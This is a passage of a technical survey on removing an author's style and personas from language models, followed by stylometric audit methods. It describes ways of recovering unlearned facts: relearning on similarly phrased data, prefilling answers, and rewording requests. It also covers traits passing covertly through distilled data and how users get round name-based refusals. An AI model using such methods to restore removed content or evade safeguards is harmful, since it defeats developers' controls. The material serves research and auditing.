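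Their first objection was that BLUR trained the models for one full pass through each new text and measured recovery only at the end. Longer texts therefore gave the models more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak.

Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps, measured recovery after each step, and reported the highest value. Texts on related subjects then lost most of their advantage. On BLUR's Harry Potter questions, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. Reporting the highest value gives a high estimate of recovery, but it does so for every text, and someone checking whether forgotten material can return would want to know the worst case.

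The researchers then used TOFU to separate subject from form. A Llama 2 model learned about all 200 invented authors and unlearned ten of them. The researchers tried to recover those ten authors' full names with new training data. The original data had given the names in answer to questions such as what was the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. One new set of data asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the original questions.

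To measure similarity of form, Yoon and colleagues counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. If that number is $d(s_1,s_2)$ and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence in characters, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the original questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the forgotten authors. These figures measure how similar the sentences are and don't measure how much the model recovered. Two other measures, based on parts of speech and grammatical structure, ranked the two sets in the same order.

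The next table shows how many of the forgotten names came back in one set of runs. The last row gives the result, with either kind of new data, for a model that never trained on the ten authors.

| | After 11 steps | After 23 steps | After 35 steps | After 47 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same authors, other questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other authors, same form of question | 20% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
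| Retrained reference, either set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

There were only ten forgotten authors, so each name accounts for ten percentage points, but the difference is still large. It is more surprising because the questions about the forgotten authors contained their names. "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait" nearly gives the answer to the question about Kuwait City, but training on such sentences did not lead the model to produce the names again. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB.

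The retrained reference makes this much stronger evidence than the PSALM scores. That model had never learned the names and did not produce them after the same extra training, so the new data did not supply them, and the unlearned model must have kept them in some form.

### Why the form of a sentence matters

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the stock phrases in the answers. They compared the model's average loss on phrases such as "The full name of the author is" with its loss on the names. During unlearning, the loss on the stock phrases rose faster. The model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer, and training on other authors' names restored that ability.

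The researchers confirmed this by writing the beginning of the model's answer, from "The full name of the fictitious author" through the details of birth to the word "is". The unlearned model then supplied the forgotten name for about 90% of such questions.

For facts, this is an argument for content-focused unlearning, which would target the name and leave the stock phrase alone, though Yoon and colleagues did not test such a method. The finding is also the closest evidence here on how unlearning affects common words. The effect was large, but it concerns one fixed phrase in reply to one type of question. A model that avoids "The full name of the author is" in those replies may use "the" and "of" as often as before elsewhere.

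An experiment on a biochemistry article suggests that sentence frames can help restore much of what a model has unlearned. Yoon and colleagues kept the frames of several sentences but replaced most of the technical terms, producing statements such as "caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". They then used this nonsense to train a model that had unlearned the article. After about 24 steps, the model answered questions on the original article almost as well as before unlearning. Training on new questions and answers in the test's format, but about unrelated subjects, restored much less of its performance. However, the nonsense still contained a few real terms, including the abbreviation of the enzyme that the article was about.

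Their Harry Potter experiment is less convincing. Questions and answers about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored a model's performance on Harry Potter trivia, sometimes to above its level before unlearning. A prose description of Harry Potter had little effect, though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. But the model was a base Llama 2, which Meta had not trained to answer questions, so practice with any questions could have made it better at giving answers it had never lost. The scores above the original level suggest that this happened to some extent.

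None of these experiments measured an author's style. They show that wording and sentence structure can bring back forgotten facts, but not whether ordinary training on other people's novels would bring back a novelist's habits. It might, if Stagg shares many sentence patterns with her contemporaries. Someone could test this by training both an unlearned model and a retrained reference on crime novels by other writers, and measuring how often each model uses "upon" after each training step.

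### Rephrasing the forget set

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose varying the form of the forget set before unlearning, so that the model can't reduce its score just by suppressing one stock phrase. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in different ways. The question about Kuwait City became a remark that someone born there in 1956 "would later become a known author", followed by a request for the name. They discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The average similarity between the forget questions and questions asking for other authors' names fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

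With the rewritten questions, no names came back after 50 unlearning steps. Supplying the beginning of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps and none later. The model also forgot faster, which limited the damage to its other abilities. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions, but it had still lost much of what it was supposed to keep.

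This remedy would need adjustment for a style. If a developer had GPT-4o rewrite Stagg's novels before unlearning them, the forget set would contain GPT-4o's prose, and the model would unlearn that style instead of Stagg's. In Yoon and colleagues' examples, only the questions changed, and the answers kept their original wording. A developer could do the same with a novel by pairing each unchanged passage with many different requests. PSALM had only one request per excerpt, so its models may have learned to avoid the excerpt only in response to that request.

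### Forgotten concepts in image models

Developers also often try to remove an artist's style or a type of content from image generators. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to restore removed concepts using a handful of pictures. They generated variations of the pictures and used them to train a LoRA, a small set of extra parameters added to the model. They also studied artistic styles, but their main figures are for nudity and for objects such as parachutes.

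How much of the lost ability the extra training restored depended heavily on the unlearning method. After ESD, which steers the model away from a concept, the training restored 60% of the lost ability to generate nudity and 81% of the lost ability to generate parachutes. After AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to get around the removal, the figures were 18% for nudity and 4% for parachutes. After a third method, SH, the training restored neither ability, but SH had badly damaged the model's pictures in general.

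Polowczyk and colleagues suggest that methods like ESD break the link between a word and a picture but leave the model able to draw the picture. A language model that refused to imitate Stagg by name but kept her writing habits would be a similar case.

A few pictures could also teach a model something new, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the old knowledge was still there. Polowczyk and colleagues addressed this by training on pictures of men only, which restored the model's ability to generate nude women too. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply copied the new pictures, but it could have combined them with other information it had about women's bodies. Training a model that had never learned to generate nudity on the same pictures would help settle this.

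## Acting directly on a style, a persona or another model's habits

A developer who wants to remove Stagg's way of writing as well as her plots could retrain the model without her novels, train it to prefer plainer versions of her sentences, or alter its internal representation of her style. They could also train a new model on the altered model's outputs, or have the model refuse requests that name her. Most of the relevant experiments deal with personas, favourite animals or the habits of other language models, so applying their results to a novelist takes some judgement.

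### Facts, opinions and manner

A persona can be a fictional character such as Inspector Pell, the personality that a developer has trained into an assistant, or the voice of a living person. A model can reproduce a persona's facts, opinions or manner without the other two. It might be unable to state where Pell lives but still write his curt replies. A newspaper columnist might not mind a model stating her date of birth, but object to it inventing new opinions in her voice. An assistant's personality may involve no facts at all. A sycophantic model agrees with its users on every subject, so no list of facts to remove would cover its sycophancy.

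Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, found that a model can forget particular answers and keep the persona that produced them. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to be impolite, collected its rude answers and used NPO to unlearn them. After 30 training steps, the share of words in the original model's rude answers that it predicted correctly fell from 97.9% to 80.0%, and the longest ending it could reproduce shrank from 21.9% of an answer to 4.2%. But a judge model's score for how completely the rudeness had gone rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. The model was mostly writing new rude answers.

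Gradient ascent and RMU scored over 70 in the same test, but only because they had ruined the model. The judge could assess only 19 and 3 of their 250 answers, respectively. NPO did better with longer training, but inconsistently. It removed almost all the sycophancy from Llama (99.5) and none from Google's Gemma 4 12B (0).

### Retraining without the source

The most reliable option is to delete Stagg's novels from the training data and retrain the model. This makes the retraining claim true by construction, if the developer finds every copy. It also removes any habits the model learned only from the novels, including diffuse ones that nobody has noticed. The style claim may still be false, because quotations and imitations remain in the training data.

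Retraining without the relevant data requires a search of all the training data and a full training run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) consider this often infeasible at scale. It is also unclear what to leave out to remove an assistant's personality. Without the later training that shaped it, the model would have a different personality or would not be an assistant.

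A developer who expects removal requests can reduce the amount of retraining by training the model in separable parts. If ten modules each learn from a tenth of the data and Stagg's novels are all in one tenth, the developer only has to retrain one module. However, the developer has to choose this design before training, each module learns from less data, and the other nine tenths may include writing by Stagg's imitators.

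Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, tried a looser version of this idea. They kept a language model fixed and added three small trainable modules, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes. When they trained an ordinary system of this kind to play 15 characters, the experts all learned much the same thing, and the model performed about as well with any one of them alone. Their own system, RoleMoE, gives the router a label for the character. Its training also rewards the use of different experts for different characters and penalises experts for changing the model in similar ways. Unlearning a character should then mainly alter the experts used for that character.

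They removed two of the characters, including Alvy Singer from the film *Annie Hall*. The table shows a judge model's scores out of 10 for the Llama version.

| | Identity | Knowledge | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed characters, before any role training | 7.41 | 7.42 | 7.15 |
| Removed characters, after role training | 7.72 | 8.22 | 7.64 |
| Removed characters, after NPO | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
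| Retained characters, after NPO | 7.85 | 8.14 | 7.65 |

Zeng and colleagues count the third row as a success because the model could still play the other 13 characters. With ordinary experts, NPO left the removed characters with scores between 2.4 and 2.7 on these measures. But the first row suggests that NPO removed far too much to support the retraining claim. Llama could already play these famous characters, so a model given no role training for two of them would probably still score about 7.

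The experiment also doesn't show that manner can be removed separately from facts, because all the scores fell together. When asked about New York, the unlearned Singer replied "It's just nothing, it's nothing", which is more a failure to answer than a change of manner. Because the router relies on the character's label, a user who described Singer's manner without the label might reach experts that can still produce it.

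### Training towards a neutral paraphrase

A developer can aim at manner more directly by pairing each of Stagg's passages with a paraphrase that says the same thing in ordinary prose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the technique that NPO adapts, then trains the model to prefer the paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

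Here $y_s$ is Stagg's passage and $y_n$ is the neutral one. "Pell" and "quay" appear in both, so the training effects on them roughly cancel. Training therefore acts mostly on the differences in wording, including function words, whereas a noun mask concentrates it on the nouns.

This also solves the problem of penalties that cancel. Take 100 places where "on" and "upon" compete, and suppose that Stagg has "upon" in 32 of them and the paraphrases have it in 2. If the model chooses "upon" with probability $x$, the paraphrases push its logit by $2-100x$ and the penalty on Stagg's text pushes it by $-(32-100x)$. The total is

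$$(2-100x)-(32-100x)=-30,$$

which is downward whatever the model's current habit. But it is still $-30$ when $x$ has reached other writers' 2%. DPO scales the push down as the model comes to prefer the paraphrases, but nothing makes it stop at the right rate. Ordinary training on the paraphrases alone pushes by $2-100x$, which does reach zero at 2%, so it may be the better choice for a developer who wants to match a retrained model.

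Paraphrasing eleven novels and training on the result would take far less compute than retraining. It would probably also reduce copying, since the model would learn to avoid the original wording. But the paraphrases retell the plots, so training on them would weaken the claim about facts.

The closest experiment is *Antislop* (2025), which targets a language model's own clichés. It identifies patterns that the model uses more than human writers do, automatically builds preference pairs from them, and trains the model on those pairs. This suppressed the patterns more than DPO did, with little measurable loss of quality. A developer could make a similar list of Stagg's patterns by comparing her writing with that of her contemporaries. This would work better for a distinctive habit, such as using "upon", than for a subtle one, such as using "the" slightly more often.

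A model trained on paraphrases also learns the habits of whoever wrote them. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found that paraphrases can pass on more than wording. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

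That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even paraphrases of insults to dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The same model wrote the paraphrases and learned from them, which probably matters a good deal. A developer should therefore not let the model that learned from Stagg write the neutral versions of her prose.

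### Subtracting a direction

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the part of the activations that corresponds to a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the procedure. From a description of the trait, the method produces some answers that show it and others that don't, and takes the difference between their average activations:

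$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations $h$ while the model writes, with $\alpha$ negative, suppresses the trait. For Stagg, the two groups could be her passages and neutral paraphrases of them, so that the content would largely cancel, though it might not cancel completely. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) suppresses content directions to imitate authors better, and starts from the idea that activations only partly separate style from content.

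Subtraction needs little computing and no training, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the subtraction. It is also hard to do well. *VSPO* (2026) cites findings that the effect depends heavily on how one builds the vector, where one applies it and how strongly, and that subtraction can disturb other traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites work in which personality directions were better at detecting a trait than at changing it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof that a steering vector is not uniquely identifiable, so a vector that suppresses Stagg's style isn't necessarily how the model represents that style.

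Li and colleagues built the change into the parameters instead. Their method, PACE, starts with two answers to each question, one in the unwanted persona and one in a desirable counterpart, such as a polite answer in place of a rude one. It computes a direction $\hat v$ from the differences. It then trains the model's internal state just before it answers, $h_i(\theta)$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;\hat v^{\top}h_i(\theta)-s_i+m\right),$$

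where $s_i$ is how far the polite state lies along the direction and $m$ is a margin. Once the state is below the polite one by that margin, the loss is zero and the push stops. A second loss pulls the rest of the state towards the polite one.

PACE removed more of the persona than any competing method in all 12 of the main comparisons, which covered three models and four personas. On Llama, it scored 100 for removing impoliteness, but the model's average on four general tests fell from 68.7 to 63.8. The second loss was essential, apparently because a model needs to learn another way to answer as well as to avoid the old one. For sycophancy on Gemma, pushing the state down along the direction scored 18.3 alone, the second loss scored 14.9 alone, and the two together scored 59.2.

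An attacking model could still elicit some of the persona by rewording each request up to five times. Under this attack, PACE's score on Llama fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for a tendency to make things up. It stayed above 90 for the other three personas tested.

These personas are broad attitudes that a judge can recognise in a single answer, whereas some of Stagg's habits only show up over many thousands of words. One direction might capture her dry narrator but not how often she uses "the". PACE also isn't meant to remove knowledge, so the edited model may still be able to describe the persona it no longer adopts.

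### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Methods that edit an existing model may leave traces of what they remove in its parameters, even when the model behaves as intended. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone, then training the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions until the two nearly agreed. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned only from the reference's predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference.

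Developers rarely have a perfect reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model, then used it as the teacher in distillation, training a randomly initialised student model on its predictions. The student retained the teacher's English ability and resisted relearning Korean far better than the teacher did. The results were weaker where the initial unlearning had been poor.

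A student that starts from nothing costs nearly as much as retraining. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining and used 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On a larger model with hazardous knowledge to remove, it lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, perhaps because the researchers could afford only a short repair.

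Korean is a favourable case because a model writing in English rarely shows its knowledge of Korean. A student copies what its teacher does, so training a new student should remove knowledge that the teacher has stopped using, but not habits that it still shows. If the unlearned model still overuses "upon", the student learns to overuse it too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The developer might try to avoid this by choosing outputs with no trace of Stagg, such as legal summaries or sums. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest this may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. According to Gisler and colleagues, that copy then chose owls as its favourite animal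 48 percentage points more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a shared starting point. In a simplified version, teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. For any input, this shifts the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

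$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So the student moves towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher did, its derivatives are different and this result is no longer guaranteed.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the starting point matters. They trained small Pythia models on numbers from teacher models that favoured an animal, then counted the students that favoured it more strongly than every control student did.

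| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur when teacher and student don't share a starting point, but it is usually far weaker. This is a reason not to train an earlier copy of the model on the unlearned model's outputs, which a developer could do if the novels entered the training data late. That copy would share a starting point with its teacher, as the student did in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. UNDO may also be more exposed to the effect than training from a random start, because it keeps part of the teacher's parameters.

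A random start may protect less when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, as it does in Lee and colleagues' method. Tang and colleagues found that preferences then passed between different models too, and that identical models had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When the researchers excluded those names, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. A developer could hardly exclude words such as "the" and "upon" from the training in the same way.

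In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia, these still produced 40–92% of the original effect when teacher and student were the same model. In OLMo, a second model family, they produced 5–36%. So in at least some models, a slight change in the frequency of common items can transmit a trait. Stylometrists identify authors by the same kind of difference.

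Several conditions weaken or stop the effect:

- **The prompt.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions were the same as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%.
- **The kind of training.** Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA adapters, and reported that it was strongest at middling sizes. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this by adjusting the learning rate for each size, after which the smallest adapters transferred most. With 25,800 number lists, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% of the time when all its parameters could change. Full training also transferred the preference, but needed far more data.
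- **The trait.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits which a steering vector cannot induce, such as a love of raccoons, do not pass to the student. In one summarising task in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a love of whales passed almost every time and a love of giraffes never did.

That last paper also offers a method for detecting and blocking such transfers. An auditor should also test for traits similar to the target, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found strong transfer among similar traits, in this case colour preferences. None of these experiments involved an author's prose, and a model instructed to love owls is a simpler case than one trained on eleven novels.

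### Tracing a student to its teacher

There is more direct evidence that distillation passes on writing style. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early model, on the outputs of one of five larger models and tried to work out which one. Comparing the student's words with each teacher's worked little better than guessing. They then replaced each word with its part of speech and looked at common sequences of four. For example, "the edge of the" becomes determiner, noun, preposition, determiner. A classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, against 20% by chance. The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but both are well above chance.

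In the example, three of the four words are function words. The patterns record how often a preposition comes at that point in a sentence, but not whether an author prefers "on" or "upon".

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, asked whether later training removes these traces. They examined 12 public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Ten of the 12 had been trained further without new R1 outputs. Their method, SCOUT, compares patterns of three to five parts of speech with each candidate teacher's average and adjusts for how similar the candidates are. It identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 models, whether the prompts were mathematical or conversational. Wadhwa and colleagues' method identified R1 for 9 of the 12 with mathematical prompts and only 1 with conversational prompts.

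All 12 models descend from two students of one teacher, R1, so they are not independent successes, and R1 may be unusually easy to recognise. Still, a developer who wants to remove another model's influence can't expect ordinary further training to do it. Deleting every mention of the teacher wouldn't help either, since the patterns contain no names. The developer could retrain without the teacher's outputs, or have someone else rewrite them, in which case the model would acquire the rewriter's patterns. The result also suggests that training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs may not remove Stagg's style. If the unlearned model keeps her sentence patterns, the fresh model will probably learn them.

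### Refusing requests that name the author

The easiest option is to block requests for a story "in the style of Winifred Stagg", either with a filter or by training the model to decline, but this doesn't remove the style from the model. A user can get round the block by referring to "the author of the Pell novels". Anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter, and Li and colleagues note that further training can weaken behaviour built into the model. A crude filter will also block a student's request for help with an essay on Stagg.

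Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it almost intact in another. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned the genre of an invented author from Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but when the same question was in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. A refusal that depends on a name could fail in the same way when a user writes the name in another alphabet.

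Refusal is more useful for protecting a living person's voice. Someone who wants to pass off an invented statement as a politician's will often name the politician in the request, so a filter can catch many such attempts. A filter would help Stagg's estate less if readers mainly want more books like hers and don't care whether the request names her.

### The options against the four claims

The table covers the case where reviews, quotations and imitations of Stagg stay in the training data. The NPO row is based on Scharrenberg and Sun's experiment with Dutch books. No one has tested the other options on a novelist's style, so those entries are inferences from the evidence above.

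| Option | Text claim | Facts claim | Style claim | Retraining claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the novels | True except for passages quoted elsewhere | Partly true, since reviews remain | Uncertain, since imitators remain | True if the developer finds every copy |
| Retraining one separate part | As above, if the novels were only in that part | As above | As above | True compared with a model built from the same parts |
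| NPO on whole passages | Strong support on the prompts tested | Partly true | Resemblance falls but doesn't disappear | Unproven without a retrained reference |
| Training towards neutral paraphrases | Copying probably falls | False, since the paraphrases retell the plots | The most direct attempt, but adds the paraphraser's habits | Unlikely, and may overshoot |
| Subtracting a direction, or PACE | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | May remove obvious features and miss diffuse ones | Unlikely |
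| Fresh model trained on the unlearned model's outputs | As good as its teacher, and harder to reverse | As good as its teacher, and harder to reverse | False if the teacher still shows the style | Only if the teacher already matches a retrained model |
| Refusing requests that name her | False | False | False | False |

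## Stylometric tests that can be applied to a model

An auditor can look for Stagg's style in the stories a model writes, or in how well the model predicts her prose. Burrows's Delta, the impostors method, LambdaG and learned style embeddings compare one text with another, so they work on a model's stories as they would on any anonymous text. Predictive comparison uses a language model's loss, so an auditor can apply it directly to the model under test.

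### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows introduced Delta in 2002, and it is still one of the most widely used measures of stylistic distance. He used the 150 most frequent words, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012). Analysts now usually choose between 50 and 500, as *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) notes. For each word $w$, the analyst takes its rate $p_w(T)$ in a text $T$, subtracts the average rate $\mu_w$ in a comparison corpus, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ across that corpus. Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts' standardised rates:

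$$z_w(T)=\frac{p_w(T)-\mu_w}{\sigma_w},\qquad \Delta(T_1,T_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left|z_w(T_1)-z_w(T_2)\right|.$$

The table gives an invented example with three words. The rates are per thousand words, with the standardised rates in brackets. The rival is another crime novelist.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Model's stories | Stagg | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 6 | 63 (0.5) | 66 (1.0) | 60 (0.0) |
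| of | 28 | 4 | 30 (0.5) | 26 (−0.5) | 30 (0.5) |
| upon | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 (1.5) | 1.2 (2.0) | 0.2 (−0.5) |

The distance from the model's stories to Stagg is $(0.5+1.0+0.5)/3=0.67$, and the distance to the rival is $(0.5+0+2.0)/3=0.83$, so Delta attributes the stories to Stagg. Without standardising, the differences would add up to 7.2 for Stagg and 3.8 for the rival. The rival would then be the closer match, because "the" and "of" are so frequent that their differences would outweigh the difference in "upon". *Boosting word frequencies in authorship attribution* (2022) reports scores of 0.823 for Delta and 0.679 for the same distance on unstandardised rates.

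Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that the averages cancel when one standardised rate is subtracted from another. Each word contributes $|p_w(T_1)-p_w(T_2)|/\sigma_w$, so an auditor can list the words that separate two texts. In the example, "of" accounts for half the distance between the model and Stagg.

A common variant, Cosine Delta, compares the direction of the two lists of standardised rates and ignores their magnitude. If a model exaggerated all of Stagg's habits twofold, Burrows's version would place it some distance from her, but Cosine Delta would give a distance of zero. Pronin and Kazartsev tried several variants on 75 novels in each of three languages, and Cosine Delta was among the most consistent at grouping novels by author. It may suit an audit better because it can still detect an imitation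 that exaggerates the author's habits.

Character names in the word list can distort the result. "Pell" would be among the most frequent words in eleven novels about Inspector Pell, so a model that had only forgotten his name would seem to have lost some of Stagg's style. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* deals with this by dropping any word missing from more than a set share of the texts.

Delta also needs long texts. If a writer's true rate of "the" is 60 per thousand words, chance alone gives the observed rate in a 500-word story a standard deviation of about 10.6, which is larger than the difference between authors in the example. At 5,000 words, the standard deviation falls to about 3.4. The problem is worse for rare words, because a single "upon" in 500 words is a rate of 2 per thousand, which would raise the standardised rate by 5.

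The more serious weakness is that one candidate is always nearest, even if none of them is the author. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* turns the distances into probabilities proportional to $e^{-c\Delta}$, for some constant $c$, but these add up to 1 across the candidates, which leaves no probability that someone else wrote the text. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) gets a yes-or-no answer by adding randomly chosen wrong authors and accepting the claimed author only if that author is nearest. With nine wrong authors, a text that resembled all ten candidates equally would still pass one time in ten.

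### The impostors method

Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter made this check stricter in 2014 by repeating it many times with different evidence. Their impostors method starts with the questioned text $T$, some known writing $A$ by the candidate, and a pool of texts by other people, the impostors. In each round, the analyst picks a random subset of the features and measures how similar $T$ is to $A$ and to each impostor on that subset alone. The score is the share of $K$ rounds that the candidate wins:

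$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\!\left[s_k(T,A)>\max_{I}\,s_k(T,I)\right],$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity in round $k$, and the term in brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. A chance resemblance usually depends on a few features and disappears in rounds that leave them out. The real author should stay closest whichever features remain.

A later version ranks the candidate among the impostors instead of counting outright wins, and favours the impostors most like the candidate. Zeng and Nini (2026) ran this version on imitations by GPT-4o in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, using 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 rounds. Koppel and Winter got useful results from texts as short as 500 words.

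The choice of impostors can decide the result. Nini and colleagues cite tests by Oren Halvani on chat logs, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was 0.92 with other chat logs as impostors, 0.74 with blogs, and 0.54 with business emails or academic articles. If the impostors in an audit were newspaper articles, almost any crime story would be closer to Stagg's novels than to any of the articles, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model still had her style. Koppel and Winter found that about 200 impostors from web searches could make up for not matching the genre, but an auditor testing for Stagg's style can avoid the problem by using crime novels by other writers.

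The method usually uses sequences of four characters as features, and these mix grammar with subject matter. Nini and colleagues observe that "f th" occurs in "of the" and "if that", but also in "grief therapy". The method is also slow, its results vary slightly from run to run, and it is hard to explain which features determined the outcome.

### Masking the subject matter

Analysts can reduce the influence of topic by hiding content words before running a test. TextDistortion, an early method, replaces every word outside a list of the most frequent ones with an asterisk. POSNoise, which Halvani and Lukas Graner published in 2021, replaces content words with part-of-speech tags and keeps the words on a fixed list, so "She stood upon the quay" becomes "she V upon the N". Besides function words in the strict sense, the list includes "however", "usually" and "on the other hand".

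POSNoise did better than TextDistortion in 34 of 42 comparisons. It clearly helped when an author's texts covered different subjects, but often lowered accuracy when they covered the same one, because the subject had helped identify the author. That loss is worth accepting in an audit because content-focused unlearning is designed to change names and facts, so a test that relies on them could show a large change in a model whose prose style is the same as before.

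### LambdaG

LambdaG, the grammar test from Nini and colleagues, uses only masked text. An analyst first masks all the texts and fits a small language model, called a grammar model, to the candidate's known writing. It predicts each word, punctuation mark or part-of-speech tag from up to nine before it in the same sentence, and falls back on shorter sequences when the longer one is rare. The analyst then draws the same number of sentences at random from other writers, fits a reference model to them, and repeats this $r$ times. If $t_k$ is the $k$-th token of the questioned text, $G_A$ the candidate's grammar model and $G_j$ the $j$-th reference model, the score is

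$$\lambda_G=\sum_{k}\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log\frac{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};G_A)}{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};G_j)},$$

where $t_{<k}$ stands for the preceding tokens in the sentence. It is a log-likelihood ratio like the one behind the Federalist study, but each word's probability now depends on its place in a sentence.

Suppose Stagg's grammar model gives "upon" a probability of 0.06 after "she V", and three reference models give it 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The logarithms of the ratios are 1.79, 1.10 and 0.69, so this "upon" adds their average, 1.19, to the score. Nini and colleagues used 100 reference models, though about 30 were enough.

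The twelve datasets included emails, chat logs, reviews and academic papers, and in each dataset half the pairs of texts had the same author. Compared with seven other methods, LambdaG had the highest accuracy on seven datasets, the second highest on four and the third highest on one. Its accuracy ranged from 0.705 for news articles to 0.955 for chat logs. Reuters editors had revised many of the news articles, which may have obscured the reporters' writing habits.

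Masking content words with part-of-speech tags made LambdaG more accurate on all twelve datasets, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points. Using plain asterisks instead of the tags made little difference. Most of the useful evidence therefore seems to lie in the unmasked words and their order.

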